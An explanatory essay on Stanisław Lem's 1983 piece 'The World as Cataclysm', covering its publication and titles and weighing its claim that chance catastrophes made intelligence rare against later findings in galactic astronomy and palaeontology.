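# Stanisław Lem's "The World as Cataclysm": chance catastrophe and the rarity of intelligence

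## What the essay is and what it argues

"The World as Cataclysm" is a 1983 essay by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), presented as a text about a book from the future. Lem argues that cosmic catastrophes, which most people see as threats to life, produced the Sun, the Earth and human intelligence. He calls this "creation through destruction". Because each accident had to happen at the right place and time, he concludes that other civilizations are probably few and that astronomers should look for them around stars with a history like the Sun's.

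Most readers know Lem for the novel *Solaris* (1961), in which scientists fail to make sense of an ocean that seems to think. SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław* recounts that he came from a Jewish family in Lwów (now Lviv, in Ukraine) and survived the German occupation on false papers. From 1971 he also wrote reviews of books that do not exist, and introductions to them. The first collection, *A Perfect Vacuum*, opens with a review of itself. In the Dutch version, *De volledige leegte*, Lem uses that review to name Borges and Rabelais as forerunners. MetaFilter's *Stanisław Lem's "A Perfect Vacuum"* (2025) quotes him as saying that the practice began "rather as a joke". His more serious explanation was that he was impatient. Turning an idea into a story took a great deal of work, and he could skip it by reviewing the unwritten book.

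Because Lem pretends to look back from the next century, he can present the conjectures of 1983 as settled knowledge. The essay's confident tone therefore comes partly from its genre.

### Publication and titles

Lem dated the essay "Berlin, May 1983". Author Wars' *Biblioteka XXI wieku* page gives the dates of the three texts in the Polish edition in order, and Lemopedia's *Library of the 21st Century Polish WL 1986* lists this one first. The German publisher Suhrkamp printed it first, in October 1983 according to Telltale Books' *The World As Cataclysm*. Friedrich Griese translated it for an 87-page paperback, *Das Katastrophenprinzip: Die kreative Zerstörung im Weltall* ("The Catastrophe Principle: Creative Destruction in the Universe"), which Author Wars' *Das Katastrophenprinzip* page calls "possibly the first world edition".

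The English and Polish versions came out almost together in 1986. Catherine S. Leach's translation is the last of three pieces in *One Human Minute*, which Kirkus Reviews lists as published on 17 February. The printers of the Polish volume, *Biblioteka XXI wieku* ("Library of the 21st Century"), finished their run of 100,350 copies in March. If those dates are right, American readers had the essay in a book slightly before Polish readers did.

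The essay appears in the Polish volume under a German and English title, "Das kreative Vernichtungsprinzip. The World as Holocaust", instead of a Polish one. The German half can be translated as "The Creative Principle of Annihilation". "Świat jako kataklizm", a word-for-word match for the English title "The World as Cataclysm", is not in the 1986 contents list and is most likely a translation back from the English.

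Both halves of the original title can also evoke the Nazi genocide. "Vernichtung" is the ordinary German word for annihilation, but it also appears in "Vernichtungslager", extermination camp. "Holocaust" meant destruction by fire long before it became the name for the murder of Europe's Jews. Lem was almost certainly aware of this, since in 1980 he had published "Provocation", a review of an invented German history of the genocide. Gajewska (2017), in *Zagłada i gwiazdy* ("Holocaust and the Stars"), studied the past in Lem's prose. The critic Jerzy Jarzębski, who wrote the afterword to the Polish volume, thinks Gajewska proved that many of Lem's scenes of mass killing draw on his memories of Lwów.

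"Cataclysm" removes all of this and leaves a word that would suit a geology textbook. The change doesn't affect the argument, since no step in it concerns human history. But the English reader misses an ugly suggestion in the original, that something valuable came out of an extermination. Suhrkamp had already softened the title before Leach did, replacing "Vernichtung" with "Zerstörung" (plain destruction) and dropping "Holocaust".

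Sources also disagree about whether the essay is presented as a review or an introduction. A New York Times review of 9 February 1986, reproduced on Lem.pl's *Lem at Amazon* page, treats all three pieces in the book as reviews. A summary on Fantastic Fiction's *One Human Minute* page says this one "pretends to be an introduction" to a book of the same title. (The summary probably comes from the trade magazine Publishers Weekly, since Open Road Media, a publisher of the book, credits the closing sentence to that magazine.) "Introduction" is the better description, because a reviewer keeps some distance from the book under review, whereas Lem, as the Times critic noticed, drops the irony in this piece and simply explains the science.

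### The silence, as it stood in 1983

SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, consists mainly of listening for signals with radio telescopes. The physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed it in 1959. Frank Drake made the first attempt in 1960, on two nearby stars, and heard nothing. A year later Drake wrote down the product that people in the field still use to organise their ignorance:

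N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

Here N is the number of civilizations in the Galaxy that we could detect at a given time, and R\* is the rate at which suitable stars form. The next two factors are the fraction of those stars with planets and the number of habitable planets around each such star. The three after that are the fraction of habitable planets on which life arises, the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence follows, and the fraction of intelligent species that build something detectable. L is the number of years they stay detectable. In 1983 astronomers had a decent figure for R\* but knew of no planets around other ordinary stars, so estimates of N could range from one to millions.

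The Fermi paradox is the tension between the number of places where civilizations could have arisen and the absence of any sign of them. The name comes from a lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, when the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. In 1975 Michael Hart argued that there are no other civilizations in the Galaxy, because one travelling well below the speed of light could settle all of it within some millions of years, the Galaxy is thousands of times older than that, and nobody has come. Others thought this conclusion was far too hasty. Carl Sagan collected scientists' signatures in defence of SETI in 1982, after Congress had cut off NASA's funding for it, and David Brin surveyed the competing explanations in "The Great Silence" in 1983.

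Lem followed these debates closely. Bereś (2006), in *Ita dixit Lem*, even credits him with helping to draft the SETI programme. This claim calls for caution, because SETI was a number of separate projects with no single founding programme.

### The argument

Lem's answer to the silence has five premises, the last of which is also the conclusion:

1. The Sun formed in a part of the Galaxy where stars explode, and the explosions helped to make it and its planets.
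2. It then spent its later history in quieter space, where life had time to develop.
3. An accidental mass extinction, the one that ended the dinosaurs, cleared the way for mammals and so for people.
4. Such a sequence, with each event at the right place and time, is rare.
5. Civilizations are therefore few, and searches should favour stars with a similar past.

According to the 1986 New York Times review, a series of "almost unimaginably violent events" created the Sun, the planet and "perhaps" intelligent life, and anyone who looks for purpose in where and when those events happened will be disappointed. The review also mentions the galactic part of the argument, which involves the corotation circle (the distance from the galactic centre at which stars orbit at the same angular speed as the spiral pattern). Fantastic Fiction summarizes the biological part, in which chance catastrophes killed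 off other species "with just as good a claim to rule the world", so mammals did not prevail by winning a contest. The summary also quotes what it takes to be Lem's conclusion, "The laws of Nature act not in spite of random events but through them." The 1986 Kirkus review focuses on the practical consequences, that we have little chance of meeting anyone and should look at stars whose location and development resemble the Sun's.

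The first two premises require opposite conditions at different times. Exploding stars must be close when the Sun forms and far away while life evolves. To meet Lem's requirement, a star must therefore form in a violent region and later move to a quiet one, so an astronomer could not check it just by asking whether the star's surroundings are safe today.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which the first three premises do not establish because they describe only one history. To show that intelligence is rare, Lem needs to know how often each event happens at a suitable moment and whether intelligence could have arisen another way. He also needs the full sequence to be very improbable. If, for illustration, three independent accidents each came out right for one star in a hundred, one star in a million would have the full sequence. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would still have 100,000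 such stars, which is too many to call "few".

The advice about searching does not depend on the claim about numbers. It holds if the Sun's history was necessary for intelligence, or at least a large help, even if that history turns out to be common. It is bad advice if intelligence can arise in many other ways, since astronomers would then be ignoring most of the promising stars. Astronomers can measure a star's age and present motion and try to reconstruct its orbit, but they cannot find out whether an impact wiped out the dominant animals on one of its planets at the right time for intelligence to evolve. Premise 3 may therefore help explain a lack of signals, but it cannot help astronomers choose which stars to search.

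Neither of the main reviewers pressed such questions. The Times critic called the piece "a dazzling summary of the latest theories of the scientific cosmologists" and warned that people who had learned their physics only a few years earlier might find it shocking. The critic thus mistook Lem's synthesis for the consensus among cosmologists, but was more perceptive about how the essay fits the rest of the book, where Lem says that probability and statistics have replaced nineteenth-century determinism. Kirkus Reviews found the volume "brief but stimulating" and much less belligerent than *Microworlds*, Lem's 1984 collection of criticism, but did not assess the astronomy.

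### Chance and silence elsewhere in Lem

Lem had worked on both themes for two decades, and his answer changed over that time. *Summa Technologiae* (1964), his long book on the future of technology, devotes a chapter to cosmic civilizations. The German table of contents, as Lehmanns reproduces it, includes sections on the statistics of such civilizations, on a "cosmic catastrophe theory", and on whether intelligence is chance or necessity. The catastrophes in that discussion come after civilizations have arisen, because Lem was weighing the idea that technological civilizations arise often but do not last, which means a small L in the Drake equation. By 1983 he placed the main limit earlier, in the factors for suitable stars and for intelligence.

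Even after that shift, Lem did not believe that we are alone. Lichański, in *Kiksy (w rozwoju) cywilizacji. Stanisław Lem wobec niebezpieczeństw postępu*, describes Lem disputing the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovsky's view and holding that our civilization is not unique. Lem's essay is compatible with this, because its search plan makes sense only if there is somebody to find.

"The New Cosmogony", the last piece in *A Perfect Vacuum*, offers a much stranger solution in the form of a Nobel lecture by an invented physicist, Alfred Testa. Testa argues that the oldest civilizations became so powerful that they altered physics itself, and that what we call the laws of nature are the current state of a game among them. In his view, we hear no signals because we are looking for something artificial against a background that we take to be natural but is itself artificial. The silent Galaxy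 is therefore full, whereas in the 1983 essay it is mostly empty. In the novel *Fiasco*, published in German in 1986, humans reach another civilization that does not want contact, and the crew tries to force it, with disastrous results. EBSCO's study guide attributes the failure to human nature and to the relation of humans to the cosmos.

Lem also asked how much of his own life, including his survival in the war, he owed to chance and how much to some order. He opens with this question in an autobiographical essay published in English in 1984 and reprinted in *Microworlds* as "Reflections on My Life". In it he tells how his father, an Austro-Hungarian army doctor captured by the Russians, was on his way to a firing squad in a small Ukrainian town when a barber from Lwów recognised him in the street. The barber, who shaved the local commander, interceded, and the prisoner went home to his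 fiancée. Okołowski (2003), in *Stanisław Lem*, lists a German text titled "Mein Leben" ("My Life") under 1983, so Lem was apparently writing about the accidents behind his own existence and those behind the Sun's at about the same time. Braun (2021) argues that the experience of suffering shaped Lem's lifelong preoccupation with chance.

Lem had already used an altered version of the barber's story in a joke directly relevant to the essay. In "Odds", the English version of a piece from *A Perfect Vacuum*, Lem (1978) reviews the works of an imaginary professor, Cezar Kouska, who tries to calculate the probability of his own birth. His parents met because a nurse walked into the wrong operating room during the First World War. For her to be there, the war had to happen and countless ancestors, going back into prehistory, had to meet and survive. The odds against his birth are so large that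 Kouska declares that either probability theory is false or the living world does not exist.

The mistake in Kouska's case is to overlook that somebody would have been born anyway, and the long odds apply only to his being exactly that person. Lem's premise 4 is open to the same objection. Every star, including the Sun, has an improbable history if described in enough detail. The Sun's history is evidence about the number of civilizations only if a star with a different history would have been much less likely to have intelligent life on its planets. For premises 1 and 2, we need to ask whether the Sun's route through the Galaxy was unusual and whether life on Earth depended on it.

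## Did the Sun's path through the Galaxy have to be special?

In Lem's account, the young Solar System spent time in a spiral arm, where stars often exploded, and then moved into the quieter space between the arms. Wilken (1999) summarizes this part of the essay in a mailing-list post, *Re: Big Bang demiurges*. According to Wilken, Lem thought such a path was possible only roughly 34,000 light years from the galactic centre, where stars pass through the arms regularly but not too fast.

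### Spiral arms and the corotation circle

A spiral arm is a band of a disc galaxy where gas is denser than elsewhere and where most massive stars form and explode. The inner disc goes round in less time than the outer disc, so an arm made of a fixed group of stars would wind up tightly within a few turns. In the 1960s C. C. Lin and Frank Shu proposed instead that an arm is a density wave, which works much like a traffic jam. Stars and gas clouds enter it, bunch up and leave again, while the wave persists and moves at its own speed.

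The bunching makes gas clouds collapse into stars. The heaviest live for less than 10 million years, so they explode before they have drifted far from the arm. A supernova close to a planet can damage its ozone layer and expose the surface to ultraviolet light. In *Cosmic Irony*, Ćirković adds that giant gas clouds may disturb the distant cloud of comets around the Sun and send some comets inwards, and that an arm crossing may change the climate.

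How often a star crosses an arm depends on where it orbits. The wave turns at the same angular speed everywhere, whereas a star's angular speed falls with distance from the centre, so stars close in overtake the arms and stars far out fall behind them. At the corotation circle the two speeds match, so a star near it drifts only slowly relative to the arms.

If a galaxy has m evenly spaced arms, neighbouring arms are 2π/m radians apart. A star with angular speed Ω covers that gap at the difference between its own speed and the pattern speed Ωp, so the time between crossings is:

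T = 2π / (m |Ω − Ωp|)

Astronomers give these speeds in kilometres per second per kiloparsec (a kiloparsec, or kpc, is about 3,260 light years). One unit equals one radian every 978 million years. If the Galaxy has four arms, a difference of 3 units gives about 510 million years between crossings, and a difference of 10 gives about 150 million. Animals have existed for a little over 500 million years, so they would have lived through about one crossing in the first case and three or four in the second.

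Lem's two premises are in tension. A star exactly on the corotation circle never enters another arm, but if it formed in an arm, it never leaves it. He therefore needs a star close enough to the circle for the quiet period to last billions of years, but far enough from it to have left the arm where it formed.

### Lem's likely source

Lem probably took the idea from the Soviet astrophysicist L. S. Marochnik, though the evidence is only a match of content and dates.

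Marochnik (1981) published the idea in *On the exceptional position of the solar system in the galaxy* two years before Lem wrote, and a fuller version was available in English by February 1983. Marochnik put the pattern speed at 24 km/s per kpc and the corotation circle only about 3% farther from the galactic centre than the Sun. He tied the Sun's position to three timescales that physicists had worked out from radioactive decay. The cloud that became the Solar System spent about 100 million years in a spiral arm, the wave acted on it for about a million years, and the system has since spent 4.6 billion years between arms. If there are two arms and stars all orbit at about the same speed in kilometres per second, the formula gives 4.3 billion years between crossings for his figures, which roughly agrees with his account.

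Marochnik also wrote that if the Sun's position is no accident, it is worth looking for beings like ourselves in the corotation circles of our galaxy and others. Lem gave very similar advice about searching, according to Kirkus Reviews.

The figure of 34,000 light years also fits. In the early 1980s astronomers usually placed the Sun 10 kpc from the galactic centre. A circle 3% farther out has a radius of 10.3 kpc, or about 34,000 light years. Wilken gives the number only as an approximation, so the match isn't conclusive, but a modern value for the corotation circle would be thousands of light years smaller.

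Lem read Russian and dated the essay May 1983, so he could have read the earlier papers. *Features of the position of Sun in the Galaxy* (Marochnik, 1983) appeared in August, too late for him to have used it. He may also have met the idea in a popular article or in conversation. If Marochnik was the source, this part of the essay rests on one astrophysicist's proposal about a number that nobody had measured well.

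### Did a supernova help to make the Solar System?

Premise 1 was closer to the mainstream. In 1976 Typhoon Lee, Dimitri Papanastassiou and Gerald Wasserburg reported that material in the Allende meteorite had once contained aluminium-26. This radioactive isotope has a half-life of 0.72 million years, so only 3% is left after 3.6 million years. Something must have made it shortly before the first solids formed. A year later A. G. W. Cameron and James Truran suggested that a single supernova had supplied the aluminium and also squeezed the gas cloud until it collapsed to form the Sun.

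The story has since become more complicated. According to *Galactic-Scale Distribution of 10Be and Its Implications for the Early Solar System* (2026), meteorites show that the early Solar System was enriched in more than ten short-lived isotopes, which don't all have the same origin. Massive stars make aluminium-26 and release it in winds as well as explosions, so its presence doesn't prove that a star exploded. Iron-60 is better evidence of a supernova because it comes almost entirely from supernovae. Beryllium-10 forms when cosmic rays break up heavier nuclei, rather than through nuclear burning in stars. An early hypothesis was that particles from the young Sun had broken up these nuclei.

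The evidence from iron-60 fits poorly with Lem's account. In 2012 Haolan Tang and Nicolas Dauphas measured the isotope's initial level at about one atom for every 100 million atoms of ordinary iron, far below what a close supernova should have left. They proposed that the aluminium-26 came from the wind of a massive star instead. Some other measurements have given higher values, so a supernova remains possible.

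A supernova also has to deliver its material without wrecking the system that receives it. *Cosmic-Ray Bath in a Past Supernova Gives Birth to Earth-Like Planets* (2025) reviews two possible targets, the dense core of gas that became the Sun and the disc of gas and dust that later surrounded it. Differences in chromium isotopes between meteorites may be evidence for delivery to the disc, but that route alone brings in too little aluminium-26. The paper's title suggests another possibility, that cosmic rays from the supernova struck the young system. If they made much of the aluminium-26 there, the explosion would not have had to inject all of it, and more young stars might have had a similar start.

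Estimates of how common such a start is do not favour Lem. Michael Jura, Siyi Xu and Edward Young argued in 2013 that the Sun's supply of aluminium-26 was "not so unusual after all". Their evidence came from white dwarfs (the remains of dead stars) that had swallowed debris from asteroids. The debris came from bodies that had melted, and aluminium-26 is the obvious heat source. Matthieu Gounelle thought in 2015 that a nearby supernova was very unlikely. He thought the Sun more likely formed in a dense shell of gas swept up by a massive star's wind, and estimated that around 1% of stars form in such places. Even at that lower estimate, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would contain about a billion that formed this way.

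It's also unclear that life needed a nearby explosion. The Earth's iron and oxygen came from earlier stars, many of which exploded, but those elements had been spreading through the Galaxy's gas for billions of years, and any star forming from that gas would have received them. Heat from aluminium-26 melts small rocky bodies and drives off water, so it could affect how wet the planets formed from them are. If so, the Sun's massive neighbours influenced what kind of planet the Earth became, which is a weaker claim than Lem's. The likeliest version of premise 1 today is that the Sun formed in gas that massive stars had recently enriched, with or without a supernova close by.

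### Is the Sun near the corotation circle?

For a while observations seemed to confirm Marochnik. *Yes, the Sun is located near the corotation circle* (Mishurov and Zenina, 1999) analysed the motions of Cepheids, which are bright pulsating stars, and put the Sun only about 0.1 kpc from the circle. *Deep Potential* (2025) reached a similar result with data from the Gaia satellite. It found a pattern speed of 28.2 km/s per kpc, which puts corotation at 8.4 kpc, 2% farther out than the Sun.

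Other data constrain the corotation radius much less tightly. Bobylev, Bajkova and Smirnov (2025), in *The rotation speed of the spiral pattern in the Milky Way galaxy*, studied masers, which are natural sources of intense microwaves in star-forming regions. They found two possible values for the radius, 9.1 kpc, outside the Sun's orbit, and 6.8 kpc, inside it, each with an uncertainty of 0.8 kpc. Which value is right depends on whether the disturbances that the arms cause in two directions have the same sign. The review *Milky Way dynamics in light of Gaia* (2025) likewise concludes that several combinations of spiral arms and a central bar can explain the motions of nearby stars.

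These differences greatly change the time between crossings. *The disrupting and growing open cluster spiral arm patterns* (2025) places the Sun 8.15 kpc from the centre with a circular speed of 236 km/s, so its angular speed is about 29.0 km/s per kpc. The table applies the formula to that value, assuming four arms and an orbit of constant size.

| Pattern speed (km/s per kpc) | Where the figure comes from | Time between crossings | Crossings in 4.6 billion years |
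|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Lowest earlier estimate cited in *Deep Potential* | 90 million years | About 50 |
| 25.8 | Bobylev and colleagues, first solution | 490 million years | 9 |
| 28.2 | *Deep Potential* | 2 billion years | 2 |
| 33 | Highest earlier estimate cited in *Deep Potential* | 380 million years | 12 |
| 35.4 | Bobylev and colleagues, second solution | 240 million years | 19 |

The result that best fits Lem's argument is also the least robust, because lowering the pattern speed from 28.2 to 27.2 would cut the time between crossings from 2 billion years to under 900 million.

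A deeper problem is that the Galaxy may not have one corotation circle for its arms. *Deep Potential* measures how fast an observer would have to circle the Galaxy for the region within 1 kpc of the Sun to appear stationary, and it notes that a single speed is not expected to hold throughout the Galaxy. In many computer simulations, arms form, wind up and dissolve, and at each distance from the centre they turn at about the same speed as the stars there. If real arms behave like this, astronomers measuring the pattern around their own star would find corotation nearby, whether that star was the Sun or one much farther in, so the Sun's position would be ordinary. The formula would also stop being useful, because a star would more often have an arm form or dissolve around it than travel from one lasting arm to the next.

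Even if there is only one favoured circle, many stars lie near it. Ćirković and Bradbury's *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* uses a standard model in which the disc's brightness falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 3 kpc. If the number of stars falls in the same way, about 3% of the disc's stars, which is still billions, are within 3% of a circle with a radius of 8.4 kpc.

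It is also unclear whether crossing a spiral arm does much harm. Ćirković cites Marochnik and Nir Shaviv among those who argue that it does. Shaviv proposed in 2002 that arm crossings had caused ice ages roughly every 140 million years, which would require a difference of about 11 units between the Sun's speed and the spiral pattern's. Andrew Overholt, Adrian Melott and Martin Pohl tested this in 2009 with a newer map of the arms and found no match with the climate record at any reasonable pattern speed. A nearby supernova could still be disastrous, but their result removes one of the main reasons for thinking that every crossing is.

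### Did the Sun move outwards?

Lem's Sun leaves an arm but stays at about the same distance from the galactic centre. Many astronomers now think that the real Sun formed much closer to the centre and moved outward to its present distance of about 8.2 kpc. It contains more heavy elements than nearby stars of the same age, and such elements were more abundant closer to the centre when it formed. Baba, Tsujimoto and Saitoh (2024), in *Solar System Migration Points to a Renewed Concept*, collect estimates of its birth distance that range from 4 to 9 kpc and cluster around 5. *The SOL (Solar Origin and Life) Project* (2026) gives 5 to 6 kpc as a possible distance.

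That journey is hard to explain, because the long bar of stars across the middle of the Galaxy should have blocked it. The bar turns like a solid object and has a corotation circle of its own, which Baba and colleagues place at 6 to 6.5 kpc. While the bar turns steadily, and if nothing else disturbs the star, a quantity called the Jacobi energy stays constant:

E_J = ½v² + Φ_eff, where Φ_eff = Φ − ½Ω_b²R²

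Here v is the star's speed as seen from the turning bar, Φ is the gravitational potential, Ω_b is the bar's angular speed and R is the distance from the centre. Since ½v² cannot be negative, a star can never enter a region where Φ_eff is larger than E_J. Φ_eff peaks at the bar's corotation circle, and a star on an orbit as nearly circular as the Sun's lacks the energy to cross it.

Baba and colleagues tested ways round this by simulating 10,000 stars that started between 4.5 and 5.5 kpc. With a steady bar and steady arms, the stars barely moved outwards. When the bar slowed from 55 to 36 km/s per kpc over 4.6 billion years and the arms were short-lived, about 0.8% of the stars reached the Sun's present region. This share varied from 0.4% to 1.4% with the strength of the arms. The slowing bar caught some of these stars and carried them outwards with its corotation circle, while others moved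 out without being trapped.

This revives the outline of Lem's story on a larger scale. Stars were forming about 2.5 times as fast at the Sun's birthplace as in its present neighbourhood, which implies more supernovae. Lethal gamma-ray bursts (flashes of high-energy radiation from collapsing massive stars or merging dead ones) were about three times as frequent. Baba and colleagues call a burst lethal if it is strong enough to destroy about 90% of the ozone layer. The Sun probably spent up to 2 billion years under those conditions before reaching a safer region.

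The timing doesn't fit Lem's claim that life needed calm to get started, though. There is good evidence of life on Earth from about 3.5 billion years ago, roughly a billion years after the Sun formed, so on this account life may well have begun while the Sun was still in the dangerous region. Calm could have mattered later, for animals, but a hazard two or three times the present one is a handicap, and showing that it makes complex life impossible would take a separate argument.

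The 0.8% figure supports Lem's view that intelligence is rare only if intelligence requires a journey like the Sun's, and it may not. *Bar-spiral interaction produces radial migration and star formation bursts* (2025) finds that most stars near the Sun formed at its present distance from the galactic centre or just inside it, so they never had to leave the inner Galaxy. Even the number of stars that made the Sun's full trip could be large. If a tenth of the disc's 100 billion stars formed between 4.5 and 5.5 kpc from the centre, an estimate based on the brightness model above, 0.8% of them is around 80 million.

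The Sun's outward trip is still uncertain. Some recent work favours a shorter, faster bar, with corotation at about 4 kpc. The Sun would then have formed outside the barrier, and only the spiral arms could have moved it. An earlier study by Martínez-Barbosa and colleagues traced the Sun's orbit backwards and concluded that it had formed near its current distance or even farther out. Baba and colleagues attribute that result to the model's rigid bar and steady arms. *Solar twins in Gaia DR3 GSP-Spec II* (2026) proposes a test using solar twins, stars almost identical to the Sun. If the bar blocks outward travel, old solar twins should be scarce in our neighbourhood.

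### The galactic habitable zone

Astronomers later developed a general version of Lem's question about location. Ćirković and Bradbury credit the idea of a galactic habitable zone to a 2001 paper by Guillermo Gonzalez, Donald Brownlee and Peter Ward. The zone is the part of a galaxy thought to be suitable for complex life. Farther out, there may not be enough heavy elements to form planets like the Earth, while closer to the centre, supernovae and other sterilising events are too frequent. The zone is therefore a broad ring, which does not depend on the corotation circle.

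In 2004, Charles Lineweaver, Yeshe Fenner and Brad Gibson estimated that the Galaxy's habitable ring lay between 7 and 9 kpc from the galactic centre, with the Sun well inside it. The ring consisted of stars between 4 and 8 billion years old, three quarters of them older than the Sun. Related work cited by Ćirković and Bradbury gives Earth-like planets a median age of 6.4 billion years, nearly 2 billion more than the Earth's. If only location and time mattered, most places like ours would have had a long head start on us.

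Later researchers questioned both edges of the ring. Nikos Prantzos argued in 2008 that nobody knew well enough how heavy elements affect the formation of Earth-like planets, or how close a supernova must be to sterilise one. Under reasonable assumptions, the zone could cover the entire disc. In 2011 Michael Gowanlock and colleagues estimated that 1.2% of all stars had at some time hosted a planet able to support complex life, and placed most of these planets in the inner Galaxy. Supernovae are more frequent there, but there are so many more stars that more planets escape. I find Prantzos's objection harder to answer, because the ring's position depends on the quantities he says are poorly known.

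Stellar migration further blurs the edges of the Galaxy's habitable zone. *Shaping Galactic Habitability* (2025) models a disc in which stars migrate by several kiloparsecs and supernovae destroy life on some of their planets. After the model's first 250 million years, gas throughout the disc has more than the minimum share of heavy elements that an earlier study set for planet formation. A shortage of heavy elements would therefore rarely prevent planets from forming, although it could still make them less common.

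Baba and colleagues propose replacing the zone with "Galactic habitable orbits", meaning that a star's whole route matters as well as its present position. Moving outwards isn't always an improvement, since the massive stars that produce one kind of gamma-ray burst do so more often where heavy elements are scarce. This is the modern proposal closest to Lem's, and it keeps his point that a star's present surroundings can be misleading. It also changes how one would follow his advice about searching. To find stars with a past like the Sun's, an astronomer would start with their ages and chemical composition, which give some indication of where they formed, and would pay little attention to how close they are now to the corotation circle.

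## Did intelligence need the extinction of the dinosaurs?

Premise 3 brings Lem's argument down to Earth: without the accident that killed off the dinosaurs, there would have been no people.

It is easy to run three claims together here:

1. Humans needed the extinction.
2. Any technological intelligence on Earth needed it.
3. Intelligence anywhere needs an event of this kind.

Lem clearly argues that humans evolved by chance. According to Kirkus Reviews, the essay treats human evolution as a wildly unlikely coincidence, and Moynihan, in *Don't Denigrate The Dinosaurs*, cites Lem for the view that we are the offspring of cosmic contingency, meaning that our existence depended on earlier accidents that could easily have gone otherwise. But Lem's conclusion that civilizations are few requires something close to the same claim about intelligence anywhere, which the history of one planet cannot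 establish. If dinosaurs really were as well placed as mammals to dominate the world, they might even have produced an intelligent species themselves.

In *Mammals Versus Dinosaurs*, Ryszkiewicz holds that humans would not exist without the meteorite, which is almost certainly true. But the same could be said of almost any large event in our ancestry, and Ryszkiewicz also lists an ice age 300 million years ago and a drought in Eurasia about 10 million years ago. As with Professor Kouska's birth, the long odds are against getting exactly us.

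### The impact, in 1983 and now

The impact hypothesis was three years old when Lem wrote. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel reported on a thin layer of clay laid down at the end of the Cretaceous period. It held about 30 times as much iridium as the surrounding rock in Italy, 160 times as much in Denmark and 20 times as much in New Zealand. Iridium is scarce in the Earth's crust and much more common in asteroids. They estimated from the amount of iridium that an asteroid about 10 km across had hit the Earth and thrown up enough dust to stop photosynthesis. Science Musings' *Apocalypse now?* describes months or years of cold and dark afterwards.

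Nobody had yet tied a crater to the layer, and many palaeontologists preferred a gradual extinction. Moynihan explains that an accident was so unwelcome because it conflicted with older ideas about extinction. Darwin had thought that species mostly lose out to better-adapted competitors, and wrote in 1860 that if every vertebrate except the reptiles died, reptiles would in time become as highly developed as mammals. Around 1900 many scientists went further and believed that lineages grow old and die from within, like individuals. An asteroid, by contrast, kills species regardless of how well designed they are. Lem was relying on a new and disputed hypothesis, as he was with the corotation circle, but the impact hypothesis has held up much better.

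In 1991 Alan Hildebrand and colleagues identified the crater, which is about 180 km wide and lies under Chicxulub in Mexico. In 2013 Paul Renne and colleagues dated the extinction to 66.04 million years ago and found that the impact happened within about 32,000 years of it. Roughly three quarters of all species died out. Huge volcanic eruptions were also occurring in India at the time, and some researchers still think they contributed, but few now doubt that the impact was the main cause.

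A later result fits Lem's emphasis on chance. In 2017, Kunio Kaiho and Naga Oshima calculated that the asteroid caused a mass extinction only because it struck rock rich in hydrocarbons, which burned and filled the upper atmosphere with soot. They estimated that such rock covers about 13% of the Earth's surface. That figure would change if, as other researchers think, sulphur or fine dust did more of the damage.

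### Were the dinosaurs already declining?

If dinosaurs were dying out anyway, mammals might have replaced them without an asteroid. Manabu Sakamoto, Michael Benton and Chris Venditti argued in 2016 that dinosaurs had been losing species faster than they gained them for tens of millions of years. Fabien Condamine and colleagues reported in 2021 that six major families had been declining for 10 million years before the impact.

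Work from 2025 suggests that dinosaurs were not in decline before the impact. Christopher Dean and colleagues analysed about 8,000 North American fossils from the 18 million years before the extinction. The number of finds peaks about 75 million years ago and then falls because geologists can reach less of the suitable rock from later years. The team estimated that the amount of land occupied by four groups of dinosaurs stayed roughly stable. Later that year, Andrew Flynn and colleagues dated a rich set of dinosaurs in New Mexico to the last 400,000 years or so before the impact. These animals differed from those living farther north at the same time, so dinosaurs had not dwindled to one uniform community.

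Most of this evidence comes from western North America, and dinosaurs may have been declining elsewhere. On current evidence, though, Lem seems to have been right that they were not already dying out.

### Bodies grew before brains

Mammals did respond quickly to the extinction. According to *Placental crises*, the common ancestor of placental mammals lived 80 to 100 million years ago and was small, and its descendants stayed small for at least 20 million years. After the extinction, maximum body size rose sharply. Tyler Lyson and colleagues found in 2019 that the survivors at one site in Colorado were about the size of a rat, and that within 700,000 years the largest mammals there reached about 50 kg.

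Ornella Bertrand and colleagues (2022) scanned fossil skulls and found that mammals' bodies grew so fast after the extinction that their brains at first became smaller in proportion. Relative brain size rose only about 10 million years later, in the Eocene, largely through growth of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles learning and much of perception. *A Digital Endocranial Cast of the Early Paleocene (Puercan) 'Archaic' Mammal Onychodectes* describes an animal that fits this pattern. It lived soon after the extinction, and its neocortex covered only a small part of the top of its brain, while a later relative had a larger neocortex.

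*Necdin* compares species by encephalization quotient, which is brain size divided by the size expected for an animal of that weight. Mammals in the age of dinosaurs had a quotient of about 0.25, and humans have one of more than 7. But that rise took 66 million years, and only one of the many mammal lineages reached the human level. The extinction made room for large mammals, some of which later became intelligent for other reasons.

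### Replaying the tape

The best-known defender of contingency is the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he imagined rewinding the tape of life to the early animals of the Burgess Shale, about 508 million years ago, and letting it run again. He thought small changes in which animals survived would lead to a completely different world, almost certainly without humans. He also assumed that consciousness would not have evolved on Earth if the dinosaurs had lived, because they had shown no trend towards much larger brains in over 100 million years.

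Simon Conway Morris, who did much of the research on the fossils that Gould admired, drew the opposite conclusion. His evidence is convergence, the independent evolution of similar solutions. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes built like cameras, although their common ancestor had no such eye. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he argued that something like us was close to inevitable once life had begun. In his view the impact only brought it forward, because a cooling climate would eventually have favoured warm-blooded mammals and birds over large reptiles anyway. But he also suspected that planets with life are very rare, which is why the book is subtitled "Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe". He therefore shares Lem's conclusion but rejects premise 3.

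Biologists have replayed a small piece of the tape. Richard Lenski has kept 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolving since 1988, freezing samples along the way. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which the species normally cannot do. When Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski restarted that population from different points in its past, the ability came back only in bacteria from later samples, which suggests that it depended on earlier mutations. This seems to support Gould, although Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues showed in 2016 that stronger selection for citrate use could produce the same trait in fewer than 100 generations, so even this accident was much more likely under different conditions.

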